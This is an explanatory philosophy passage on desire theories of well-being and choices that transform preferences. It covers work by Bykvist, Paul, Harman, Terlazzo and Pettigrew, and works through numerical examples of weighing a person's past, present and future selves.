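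These replies show that the theories can be made very similar, but not that they are the same. The paper's own main objection seems to separate them. If my judgement determines how well my life is going, I can make it go perfectly just by deciding that it is. The paper calls this automaximisation, and adds that I could give any reason, such as that two is a prime number. But if I want above all to have raised a family and I haven't, deciding that my life is perfect doesn't fulfil that desire. I would have to stop wanting a family, or start wanting above all that two be prime, and people can't change their deepest desires just by deciding to.

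The other objection does apply to both theories. Dogs presumably can't judge their lives as a whole or have preferences about them, and neither can some people with cognitive disabilities. If well-being depends entirely on such attitudes, these beings have no well-being, and setting fire to a dog doesn't make it worse off. The paper stresses that the dog's well-being would be undefined, not zero, like the bank balance of someone who has no account.

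A defender could say that well-being is happiness for dogs and life satisfaction for us. But then, somewhere in our ancestry, a parent and child with almost identical minds would have differed greatly in what their good consisted of. A defender could instead appeal to what the dog would think of its life if it were able to judge. The paper answers that a dog with that ability would be a different sort of being judging a different life, and that if such hypothetical judgements count, even Mount Everest might have a well-being. The point about Everest is weak, because a desire theorist can limit the test to beings that have desires, but the point about the dog is harder to answer. Summative theories avoid the problem because they count local desires, such as a dog's desire for its dinner.

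### Small daily wants and mixed views

Many people can think about their lives as a whole but rarely do. Heathwood says that not everyone who lives in the moment has a worthless life, but a purely global theory seems to imply that nothing could make these people's lives good. Even reflective people have no view about most of their days. If someone's shower runs cold every morning for a year, that is slightly bad for her, though it conflicts with no plan she has made.

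Parfit could reply that someone who wants a hot shower each morning would, if shown two lives that differed only in their showers, prefer the one with hot water. Heathwood thinks a theory of this sort, which asks what people would want if they had global desires (desires about their lives as a whole), is worth considering. But this person would prefer that life *because* she wants a hot shower each morning, so it would be simpler to count her daily wants.

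Mixed views count momentary desires but give extra importance to global preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the global theory gives global preferences "some priority" and doesn't say that nothing else counts. *Global Preferences* proposes something similar. On this view, if you are already addicted to a drug, you are better off getting it each morning. But to compare a life of addiction with one in which you were never addicted, we should ask which you would prefer, even if the addicted life contains more fulfilled desires.

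With the numbers in the drug case, the addict's wish prevails if we multiply its weight by anything over 2.5. But an example from Heathwood raises a problem for giving it this priority. Because of a severe religious upbringing, a woman has a standing preference against certain innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. He thinks it would be best for her to lose the aversion, but that if she can't, she should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion. Suppose she wants to dance every day with a strength of 10, and her aversion to dancing has a strength of 2. These are the same numbers as in the drug case, so any weight that implies the addict should refuse the drug also implies that this woman should stop dancing.

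To treat the two cases differently, we need a difference that the weights leave out. One is that dancing appeals to her, while Parfit's addict is merely driven to take the drug. Heathwood suggests that desire theorists could count only desires whose objects a person finds truly appealing. This would exclude the cravings but keep the dancing, the hot showers and the dog's dinner. Since it wouldn't give global preferences any priority, the drug case would no longer be a reason to do so.

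## Choices that change what the chooser will want

Suppose you are deciding whether to marry, and you know you will end up preferring the option you didn't choose. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what it would be prudent to do. In his example, marrying would give you perfectionist ideas about marriage that your own marriage would fail to meet. If you stayed single, your standards would be lower, and marriage would look better to you than single life.

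Nagel's woman has one life and changes in the course of it. Here you have two possible lives and will lead only one of them. We can still draw an attitude matrix, with rows for the lives in which you would hold the attitudes and columns for the lives they are about. Bykvist gives numbers for a case of this type, and they fit the marriage story well:

| | About married life | About single life |
|---|---|---|
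| **Held if married** | −2 | 0 |
| **Held if single** | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the life you are not leading gets the higher number. As with Nagel's case, Bykvist assumes constant attitudes and equal lengths.

### How you feel about the life you are leading

Bykvist argues that a life should be judged by how you would feel about it while leading it. You would mildly dislike being married (−2) and rather like being single (6), so on his view you should stay single. Once single, you would rate marriage at 8, but that rating doesn't count because you wouldn't be married when you held it.

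This is diagonalism applied to lives instead of periods, and its rivals look weaker here. If we added down the columns, an unmarried person's well-being would depend partly on attitudes she would have had only if she had married. Bricker considers a rule of this kind and finds it hard to see why he should care about the attitudes of other possible versions of himself. He calls them "a pretty shabby lot", since for every mistake he could have made, one of them made it.

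McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, broadly accepts Bykvist's solution. If your choice will create one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, you should create the one who will be better off. This leaves open how well off each self would be, which McKerlie thinks depends partly on regret. His example is someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to his best ideas.

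A simple way to include regret is to take your rating of the life you lead and subtract the amount by which you prefer the best alternative. Single life then scores 6 − 2 = 4 and married life −2 − 2 = −4, so you should still stay single. But Bykvist shows that this method can go badly wrong. Suppose that, whichever of two lives you led, you would rate the first at 0 (neutral) and the second at 20. Suppose also that leading the second would make you rate some third life, perhaps an unattainable one, at 100. The second life would then score 20 − 80 = −60 and the first 0 − 20 = −20, so the method ranks the first life higher even though you would prefer the second whichever of the two you led.

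He also thinks the subtraction is redundant. You rate your life as a whole, including any regrets in it, so the man with the unwritten book has already taken his regret into account.

### Preferring the same life either way

In the marriage case your preference depends on which life you lead. It may seem that when it doesn't, your preference should settle the matter. Bykvist shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a philosopher must choose between teaching at Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, and that her attitudes would be as follows:

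| | About teaching | About fiddling |
|---|---|---|
| **Held if she teaches** | 0 | −2 |
| **Held if she fiddles** | 8 | 6 |

Two principles seem natural for a desire theorist:

1. A life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
2. If she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then it is better for her.

By the first principle, fiddling is good for her and teaching is not, because she would be neutral about teaching. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so teaching is not better. But by the second principle teaching is better, because she would prefer it in either life.

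In the later version of the argument, *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?* (Bykvist, 2010) replaces the second principle with one about what a person must prefer. The same numbers cause trouble for this kind of principle. If fiddling is better for her, she ought to prefer it, but she would prefer teaching whichever she chose, and nothing in the story makes her irrational.

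Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up the second. He concludes that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her, even when she would have the same preferences in both. Another of his cases makes this easier to accept. Suppose the philosopher would hate both lives if she taught (−20 each) and love both if she fiddled (20 each). She would be indifferent between the two lives whichever she led, so her preferences imply that they are equally good for her. But she would hate her life if she taught and love it if she fiddled.

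An economist may object that we can't compare how much two possible versions of a person favour things, and that we should stick to preferences. Bykvist replies that we can define favouring something as preferring it to something one is indifferent towards. We would still have to compare the strength of preferences across lives, but so would anyone resolving a case like the marriage one by weighing preferences.

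### Getting what you want and wanting what you get

If a life is better for you the more you would favour it while leading it, you can do well either by changing your life to suit your attitudes or by changing your attitudes to suit your life. Bricker, who defended a similar rule in 1980, openly accepts this. In his view, "Make the world conform to your preferences!" and "Make your preferences conform to the world!" are equally directives of prudence.

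He reaches this view by comparing two tests of prudence. Let U(A, B) be how highly a person leading life A would rate life B, averaged over the whole of life A. Under the first test, leading A was prudent if she rates no alternative above her own life, so that U(A, A) ≥ U(A, B) for every other life B she could have led. Under the second, it was prudent if no alternative would have satisfied her more if she had led it, so that U(A, A) ≥ U(B, B) for every such B.

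Bricker rejects the first test because of an imaginary pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave is miserable even by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever happens to anything that could have happened. He therefore passes the first test but fails the second, because without the pill he would have had a life he rated positively.

The second test also has controversial implications. A would-be philosopher can take his only job offer, in rural Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He hates the thought of country life, and would go on hating it if he drove a taxi. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied than he would be as a taxi driver. The second test implies that he should move, and Bricker agrees. But the test also seems to imply that, if he could instead take a complacency pill that would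 make him completely satisfied with his life whatever happened, he should take it. Bricker answers that such a sharp break in a person's preferences is tantamount to death, so taking the pill is like suicide. He adds that survival may be a matter of degree.

A choice can change what a person wants without ending her life. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and would become one if she took the final tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot on Earth. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* defines Scoreism as the view that her reasons depend only on how much well-being each option would give her. On that view, she has equal reason to take the tests or the pill, because either would give her a long future of doing exactly what she wants.

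Most people think Faith should take the tests. Dorsey agrees in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), and rules out two easy explanations. The first is that it is hard to change what one wants in real life, but the pill is certain to work. The second is that only the preferences she would have if fully informed count, but we can suppose the pill changes those as well.

Dorsey's own explanation starts from the object version of the desire theory, on which the things Faith wants are themselves the goods, and her reasons are reasons to obtain them. Which things count as goods depends on the preferences she will have if she doesn't interfere with them, so being an astronaut counts and being a contented pilot does not. Taking the pill doesn't obtain any of these goods. Dorsey therefore calls it "aprudent", meaning that prudence gives her no reason for or against it. On his view, her failure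 to become an astronaut is imprudent.

The philosopher David Sobel suggested a difficulty to Dorsey. If you have an idle wish for something you can't get, and a pill would make you want something you can get, why not take it? Dorsey replies that well-being scores might themselves provide weak reasons, which would be enough to decide such cases. He also doubts that a wish you would happily trade away expresses your values. These replies work for whims, but an important desire can also be hopeless. Suppose Faith fails the medical examination and can expect decades of frustration. Giving her the pill would then seem kind, and a theory on which she has only weak reasons to take it seems too strict.

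### Arneson's pill and the value of new desires

Faith would be equally well off with or without her pill, but Richard Arneson describes a case in which taking a pill would give him more desire satisfaction over his lifetime. He imagines that he is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. If he took the pill, he would give up everything he now cares about, because it would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

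John Rawls objected in 1982 to theories that recommend this kind of exchange. He argued that they treat us as "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty or conviction for a life that ranks higher on a public measure of well-being. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve requires that each person can recognise a public measure as including what she wants for herself, with weights that reflect her own priorities. Someone who cares which preferences she has could hardly recognise a measure on which losing them all counts as an improvement.

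We may dislike Arneson's pill partly because the new desires are of low quality. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules sets this aside by supposing that the pill would make Arneson want only to learn about the world. He would abandon Sam and live modestly, happily reading science all day. St. Jules still thinks the pill would be worse for him if he doesn't want to take it. Global preferences don't explain why, since we can suppose that the pill gives him new global preferences too and that he does better overall even when we count them.

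St. Jules relies on the idea that we should treat people as they would have us treat them. Forcing the pill on Arneson would override desires he already has, while not giving it to him would frustrate no desire for science, because he would never have one. Making a teenager save for her old age is different, because she will want money then whether or not she saves.

St. Jules concludes that we should adopt a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but not to create satisfied ones. Such views are modelled on person-affecting views in population ethics, which favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. One version counts only the preferences people have now, but then a young woman's future wants give her no reason to save. Another counts the preferences that will exist whatever we choose, so her future wants count too.

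On any such view, newly created desires can't outweigh the ones they replace, which makes it hard to recommend some changes that seem worthwhile. Suppose Bricker's philosopher rates driving a taxi at 2 and living in Wyoming at −5, but would rate Wyoming at 9 if he lived there. If the 9 can't count in favour of moving, he should keep driving the taxi. A defender could reply that people who cultivate a taste usually want to acquire it, so their existing preferences support the change. That is true of someone who takes up opera on purpose, but not of the philosopher or of a small child whose parents teach her to love music.

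The view also needs a rule for new desires that go unfulfilled. If they don't count at all, giving someone a craving that will torment her for life is not wrong in itself. If frustrated new desires count against a change and fulfilled ones never count for it, almost any big change looks bad, since parenthood and emigration bring many new frustrations. The best option may be to let fulfilled new desires offset frustrated ones, but not to count any surplus as a benefit. That rules out the craving and permits parenthood, though it still gives nobody a reason to become a parent for the sake of the joys to come.

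A compromise is to let new desires count, but require the gain to exceed some threshold before it can justify replacing the old ones. The philosopher could then move to Wyoming if he would be happy enough there. St. Jules rejects this because it still imposes something on people that their own attitudes don't support. But anyone who thinks both that the philosopher should move and that Arneson should stay with Sam needs something like this threshold.

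### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

So far we have assumed that you know how you would feel about each life. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that you can't know this for some of the most important choices. Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach you something you could not have learned any other way. Some also change your deepest preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main real-life example is having a first child. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) also uses parenthood as an example of a choice that is very likely to change what you value.

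The standard way to make a rational choice is to assign a value to each possible outcome, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul thinks that the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it would be like for you. If you can't know what it would be like, you can't assign the value. You could use your present preferences instead, but the experience may replace them. Bykvist tells you to compare the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and Paul argues that you can't know one of them.

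She proposes that you instead ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become in it. You can have a child because you want to make that discovery, or remain childless because you don't.

The obvious reply is that you can learn how much you would like something without learning what it is like. If nearly everyone who resembles you in relevant ways loves a food, that is good evidence that you would too, even if you can't imagine the taste. You could likewise rely on what parents report. Paul answers that averages may not apply to you, and that if you let statistics overrule your own sense of what you want, you are no longer deciding from your own point of view. The first answer is a reason for uncertainty, which decision theory can handle by giving probabilities to the different values an outcome might have, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes.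 The second is about authenticity, and relying on evidence may not threaten that. People use other people's experience when they choose a career or a place to live, and their decisions still seem to be their own.

Desire theorists also reply that parenthood can be good for you because you want to raise a child and do, not only because of how it feels. But whether it is good for you in this way depends on what you will want, which the experience may also change.

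Paul's positive proposal is also incomplete. Joining a cult would reveal a new way of life and a new self, but few people think a desire for discovery is a good enough reason to join. We have to weigh the value of discovery against how well things are likely to go, so we need at least a rough estimate of the value that Paul says we can't know.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often justify a big decision by predicting that they will be glad they made it. Elizabeth Harman argued in a 2009 paper that this prediction can be true, and the later gladness reasonable, without giving them a reason to go ahead.

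In one of Harman's cases, the parents of a deaf baby could restore his hearing with an implant. They expect that if they don't, he will grow up to be glad they didn't. They may be right, since by then his friendships, his language and much of what he values will be closely connected to his being deaf, and it would be reasonable for him not to wish these away. But Harman thinks the parents still can't infer that they should refuse the implant. In a similar case, which goes back to Parfit, a fourteen-year-old girl wants a baby. She will love the child and so will be glad she didn't wait, but it would have been better to wait.

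In both cases the decision creates the attachments that make the person glad. If the girl waited and had a different child at twenty-five, she would love that child too and be glad that she had waited. Because she would be glad either way, her gladness doesn't favor either choice. The reasoning works in ordinary cases such as going to the dentist, where you will be glad if you go and regret it if you don't.

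A desire theorist can agree with Harman about the inference, though some critics of desire theories might take her cases as evidence against them. If you are glad of your choice, you prefer your life to the alternative while leading it, which is a comparison within one row of the matrix. Bricker's slave also prefers his life in this way. On Bykvist's rule, the girl has to ask how much she would favour each life if she led it, and being glad in one of them doesn't tell her that. The two approaches may still disagree about the baby. If he would favour both lives equally, Bykvist's rule implies that neither is better for him, whereas someone who thinks that hearing is valuable in itself can say that he has lost something.

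### Adaptive preferences

Adaptive preferences are preferences people form in response to having few options. A sixteen-year-old girl wants to study, but her family keeps her at home and marries her off young. By fifty she is devoted to her household and wants no other life. Was this life bad for her, and should anyone now try to change it?

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. If a transformative experience gave a woman her preference, its object may now be better for her than the alternatives. But a different transformation, such as the one university would have brought, might have been better for her as a girl, before the change. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on most of the widely defended theories of well-being.

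The two claims need not commit us to the relativism that Bykvist treats as a last resort, because they can be about different options. At sixteen, the girl could have become a woman who loved her studies. At fifty, she can no longer have that life, and the alternative to the household may be a late education that she doesn't want. Suppose she would have rated the life of study at 9 if she had led it, and that she rates her present life at 5 and would rate a forced change at −3. Looking ahead from sixteen, the life of study is better than the household, but looking ahead from fifty, the household is better than a forced change. We can therefore condemn what her family did and still respect what she wants now.

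The ratings could also have favoured the household, since people with restricted lives often learn to want little and so are easier to satisfy. If the woman would rate the household at 9 and a life of study, with its ambitions and disappointments, at only 5, then the rule implies that her family did her a favour. Bykvist can avoid this by counting only autonomous preferences, but then he needs an account of autonomy that includes the Wyoming philosopher's new love of rodeos but excludes the woman's love of her household.

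## Weighing past, present and future selves in one decision

On Bykvist's rule, someone choosing between two lives should compare how much she would favour each while leading it. Her view of them when she chooses has no special importance. Richard Pettigrew thinks that such rules give too little weight to a person's present values. He wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after struggling for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that he would dislike having less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He was unsure whether to go by the values he had or by the ones he might acquire.

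Pettigrew argues that a person should decide using both her present and future values, and sometimes her past values as well. He treats her as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the group, but he says in his piece for Open for Debate that it will at some point pass that power to the next self.

### Averaging the selves' ratings

To apply the theory, a person lists the ways things might turn out if she chose a given option, including how her values would develop. For each possibility, she takes a weighted average of the ratings that her selves would give it. She then multiplies each average by the probability of that possibility and adds up the results. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is:

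V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here P(s | a) is how likely she thinks possibility *s* is if she chooses *a*. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how highly her self at time *i* rates choosing *a* in *s*, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight in *s*. The weights in each possibility add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest value.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to stay in her home town or move abroad. When she was younger she was very attached to the town. She now leans slightly towards moving, and she expects to grow more adventurous whichever she chooses. If she is certain how each option would turn out, we need only the averages:

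| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staying** | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| **Moving** | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

With the first weights, staying scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.0 and moving scores 6.1, so she should move. With the second weights, which give her past self half the total weight, she should stay.

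Suppose she might be homesick, in which case her future self would rate moving at 1 instead of 9. With the first weights, the average for moving would then be 3.7. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of homesickness, moving is worth 0.7 × 6.1 + 0.3 × 3.7 = 5.38, still more than staying. She should stay only if the chance is above about 46 percent.

These probabilities come only from the present self. Pettigrew argues that the selves all want their beliefs to be true, and that if her present beliefs respond properly to her evidence, they already take account of what she used to think and might come to think. Her other selves therefore can't complain if she relies on her present beliefs, but they could if she relied only on her present values, because the selves share no aim that would make those values the best guide to theirs.

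### Why an average?

The selves could instead vote, using only the order in which each ranks the options. Pettigrew objects that voting ignores their reasons, so it treats selves alike when they prefer the same thing because of very different beliefs and values. Voting is also limited by Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all of a few modest conditions.

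Even if we use the ratings themselves, we could combine them with a median or a geometric mean. Pettigrew's argument for a weighted average relies on the principle of minimal mutilation, that the group's ratings should lie no further than necessary from those of its members. We can plot each self's ratings of staying and moving as a point, with the past self at (8, 2), the present self at (5, 6) and the future self at (3, 9). The weighted averages are the points in the triangle with these corners. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's implies that for any point outside the triangle, some point inside it is closer to all three selves. For a point inside, no other point is closer to all three.

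The geometric mean illustrates this. We multiply the three ratings of each option and take the cube root, which gives staying 4.9 and moving 4.8. That point is outside the triangle. The weighted average that gives staying 5.6 and moving 5.2 is closer to every self:

| Distance from | Geometric mean | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| **Past self** | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| **Present self** | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Future self** | 4.7 | 4.6 |

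The argument assumes that we should measure how far apart two selves are the way we measure the distance between two points on a map. Pettigrew derives this from five conditions. Under the most important one, if two people rank a pair of things in the same order, swapping one person's ratings of the two things so that they disagree must put them further apart. Someone who rejects that condition could measure distance by adding up the differences between ratings, and then the median has a good claim to be closest to the group.

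The argument also doesn't determine which point in the triangle to choose. Even the corners, which each give one self all the weight, count as weighted averages. So the argument doesn't rule out a woman giving all the weight to her present self. To criticise her, Pettigrew has to rely on his claim that her other selves would have a complaint.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Suppose we triple the past self's ratings, so that she gives staying 24 and moving 6. With the first weights, staying now scores 8.2 and moving 6.9, which reverses the advice. That would be reasonable if the new numbers meant that she used to care three times as much, but they might describe the same attitudes as the old ones.

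We measure how much someone values things by the risks she would take for them. We give her worst outcome one number and her best outcome a higher number. Anything in between gets its number from the gamble between best and worst that she considers equally good. The two starting numbers are arbitrary, so we can triple all her numbers, or add ten to each, and still describe her preferences correctly. Pettigrew compares averaging such numbers across selves to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

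One way to compare the preferences of different selves would be to score each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. But then a man could raise the score of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a new worst outcome, since that would raise his scores for everything except his best outcome.

Another solution is to look for things that a person values equally before and after she changes. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but she knows the training would probably make her value conformity more. She might expect to like chocolate ice cream as much as she does now. If she joins the police, though, she will rate her whole life there more highly, whatever ice cream she eats, so only the gap between her ratings of chocolate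 and vanilla will stay the same.

We can use a constant gap to find the size of the units on each self's scale, but not where zero is. This matters when a choice determines which future self will exist. If we add ten to every rating by the self Aneri would become in the police, the case for joining gets stronger while the case for conservation work stays the same.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change over time in how someone rates one thing with a gap between her ratings of two things at the same time. Suppose the woman in our example now rates moving abroad to a flat at 6 and to a house with a garden at 9. If she can judge that her rating of the flat will rise over the years by as much as the gap between those two ratings, then her future self rates the flat at 9. She might also judge that her rating of staying will fall from 5 to 3, the same drop that a longer journey to work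 would cause today. Together, these two judgements fix the unit and the zero of her future self's scale.

This is a sensible method for moderate changes, since people do say things like "I'd miss this place now as much as I used to miss my friends." It is less convincing when values change deeply. Pettigrew doubts that we can use empathy to compare the selves, because he may be unable to imagine well enough how he would see things as a parent. But to say how far his rating of parenthood would rise, he has to compare his present attitude with the one he would have as a parent. Comparing differences is easier than judging absolute strengths, but this difference still involves an attitude he has never had.

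Pettigrew could treat this as ordinary uncertainty and assign probabilities to several possible sizes of the change, which is also how he answers Paul's claim that we can't know what such experiences would be like. This would work if there is a fact about how much the man would care as a parent compared with how much he cares now. Pettigrew thinks there is, because he takes the strength of a desire to be a real feature of the mind that shows in how much someone hopes for a thing, how disappointed she is to lose it, and what she would risk for it. These signs let us make a rough comparison even after a big change, though probably not one precise enough to tell a future 9 from a future 7. That difference doesn't matter in our example with the first weights, because moving would still score 5.5 against 5.0, but it would matter in a closer case.

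### How much weight should each self get?

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires very little beyond using some weighted average of the values of our past, present and future selves. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that reason doesn't tell us what to value, and Pettigrew takes a similar view of how much weight to give each self's values. He offers considerations a person might use in setting the weights, and the few firm requirements he accepts are closer to moral ones.

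Pettigrew thinks a person could feel alienated from her own decisions if she had to give all her selves equal weight, even though that might seem fairest. She may share few memories or values with herself in fifty years' time. Equal weights also make it too easy to gain by changing one's values. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either campaign for reform or do nothing and learn to like the oppression. If she campaigns, her past, present and future selves would all rate her world at 4. If she does nothing, her past and present selves would rate it at 2 and her future self at 9. With equal weights, campaigning averages 4 and giving in about 4.3, so she should prefer to give in, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

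He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values, at least on matters relevant to the decision. In one version of Aneri's case, all her selves would rate conservation work at 6. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2, but her future self in the police would rate it at 18. She should join only if that future self gets more than a quarter of the weight, and the difference between its values and her present ones is a reason to give it less weight.

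Under this proposal, a future self can't always win by caring more. As its ratings become more extreme, they also move further from the present self's, so its weight falls. This protects people from being overruled by fanatics they might become, but a future self who has good reason to care intensely may also count for less because of that intensity.

### The weight of the past

Many philosophers think we have no reason to honour desires we have abandoned. Pettigrew disagrees, and his main example is Blandine. For years she wanted to express emotions through music, and she gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to physics. Now, on the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

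Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, who is deciding whether to go to university. Roshni's late grandmother put her own interests aside to educate her and hoped she would go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this tip a close decision. Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from someone else's sacrifices ought to give that person's preferences some weight. Since Blandine now benefits from sacrifices her past selves made, he thinks she ought to give their preferences some weight too, and more weight the bigger the sacrifice.

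Unlike Blandine, Roshni's grandmother never changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's past selves didn't change their minds either, but stopped existing while they still loved music. This reply works only if "selves" is more than shorthand for one person at different times. Anyone who thinks Blandine is one person who wanted to be a musician and then changed her mind can say that she was free to release herself from the old ambition.

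Pettigrew's account of what counts as a sacrifice also raises a problem. He excludes anything done in the hope of compensation, so that people can't create obligations by doing favours they expect others to repay. If the grandmother taught Roshni so that Roshni would go to university, the teaching was an investment and Roshni owes her nothing on this ground. By the same standard, Blandine owes her past selves something only if they studied to give her a free choice later. But a girl who practises for years usually does so because she wants to be a musician. The principle then gives her later self no obligation in the cases where the past desire was strongest and explains most of what her past selves gave up.

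In the example of moving abroad, the past self's weight can change the decision only if it is fairly large. If we keep the present and future selves' weights in the ratio of 5 to 3, staying is the better choice only when the past self gets at least about a third of the total weight.

### Weights that change over time

The present self is always changing, so someone who favours her present self will change her weights over time. In 2018 Arif Ahmed objected to a similar idea of Parfit's, that we may care less about future selves to whom we are less closely connected. As Pettigrew explains the objection, much of what is on our minds now will be gone in an hour, so we are far more closely connected to ourselves in a minute than in an hour. But we are hardly more closely connected to ourselves in a year and a minute than in a year and an hour. We would therefore discount steeply over the next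 hour, but very little over the same hour next year. When next year comes, we would discount steeply over that hour too, so our preferences about it would have changed.

Other people can exploit changes like this. Suppose a friend offers you a free ticket to the musical *In the Heights*, and in the morning you pay a little to get a ticket to *Hamilton* instead. By the afternoon your preference has reversed, and you pay again to swap, so you have paid twice for a ticket you could have had for free. Ahmed concludes that discounting in this way can be irrational.

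Pettigrew accepts that his theory allows such switches but denies that they are irrational. Someone who wanted *In the Heights* all day would have saved money in this case, but with no chance to swap in the afternoon, they would have chosen worse by the standards of your morning preference. No set of preferences does better in every situation from both points of view. This is a good defence of having preferences that change, but it is less help to someone who can see the change coming and has to decide whether to pay for the first ticket.

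### Does the theory give enough guidance?

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, admires the book but thinks its practical use is limited. Since almost any weights are rational, a person can usually decide however she likes and then find weights that support her decision. The woman in our example can justify either staying or moving.

Burri also questions the advice to favour selves with similar values. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should commit himself, and can explain this by giving less weight to the retired Fernando, whose values are so different from his present ones. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows she will later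 prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later and better values.

Pettigrew can accept this. He presents his list of considerations as incomplete, so he could add that morally better values deserve more weight. He also says that we might give no weight to a self whose values are impermissible. Burri objects to this flexibility because the theory fits whatever we decide about Fernanda and so doesn't help us decide. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

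In his 2021 review for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, David Strohmaier suggests that Pettigrew is too quick with higher-order utilities, which measure how much a person values having certain values. Pettigrew gives them about three pages, though he returns to them later in the book. He objects that relying on them would give them a veto over a person's other values, but they could affect how much weight each self gets without having a veto. Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and wishes he cared a little more about fun. If only similarity to his present values matters, a more playful future Giang gets less weight than one who stays the same, even though the playful one is who he wants to become.

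### Using only present values

The simplest rival view is that a person should decide by her present values alone, which is how standard decision theory is usually understood. On this view, the woman in the example should move, because her present self rates moving at 6 and staying at 5. Tripling her past self's numbers makes no difference, and she needs no common scale to compare her ratings at different times.

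This view doesn't have to be short-sighted. Her present values can include concern for her later selves, just as they can include concern for her children. Suppose the 5 and the 6 leave out this concern, and she cares about her future self's ratings half as much as her present ones. Staying then scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and moving scores 6 + 4.5 = 10.5. These totals rank the options as Pettigrew's theory would with weights of two-thirds for the present self and one-third for the future self. But she again needs a common scale to compare the strength of her future self's wishes with that of her present ones. She also has to avoid counting the future self twice. If her 6 for moving already reflects the thought that she'll be happy abroad when she is older, she shouldn't add her future self's 9 as well.

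The two views differ about people who don't care about their later selves. If a young man is indifferent to his old age, the present-values view gives him no reason to save for it. Pettigrew says the young man owes his future selves some weight because his decisions affect them. But Pettigrew describes this as something like a moral duty, so he also doesn't have to call the young man irrational. The dispute is then mostly about whether we owe anything to our later selves, and we can't resolve that with the mathematics of averaging.

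### Ranking options only when every self agrees

Economists who model a person as a series of selves sometimes use a more cautious rule, the Pareto criterion. Under this rule, one option is better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. When the selves disagree, the criterion doesn't rank the options.

A criterion that requires all the selves to agree can't rank staying and moving, because the past self prefers to stay and the others prefer to move. It would favour moving if we left out the past self, so we still have to decide which selves to include. The more we include, the less often they will all agree. But the criterion can rule out bad options. Suppose the woman could also move to a dull suburb nearby, which her three selves would rate at 1, 4 and 2. Each of them prefers staying, so the suburb is worse than staying, and we don't need weights or a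 common scale to show this.

| Method | Result | If the past self's ratings are tripled |
|---|---|---|
| **Average, weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3** | Move | Stay |
| **Average, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2** | Stay | Stay |
| **Present values only** | Move | Move |
| **All selves agree** | No ranking | No ranking |

A weighted average also ranks the suburb below staying, whatever the weights. When the selves share the same beliefs, Pettigrew's theory agrees with the Pareto criterion wherever the criterion gives an answer, and it also ranks options that the criterion leaves unranked. The theory can contradict the criterion when the selves' beliefs differ.

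Pettigrew gives an example in which averaging two people's ratings favours an option that neither prefers. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, which they both rate at 0. The film is either a biography of the president or a drama about the city. Maura rates the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75 percent sure it is the biography. Noni's ratings are reversed, and she is 75 percent sure it is the drama. Each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, so both want to go. But if we give their ratings equal weight, each film averages −1, so they should stay at home.

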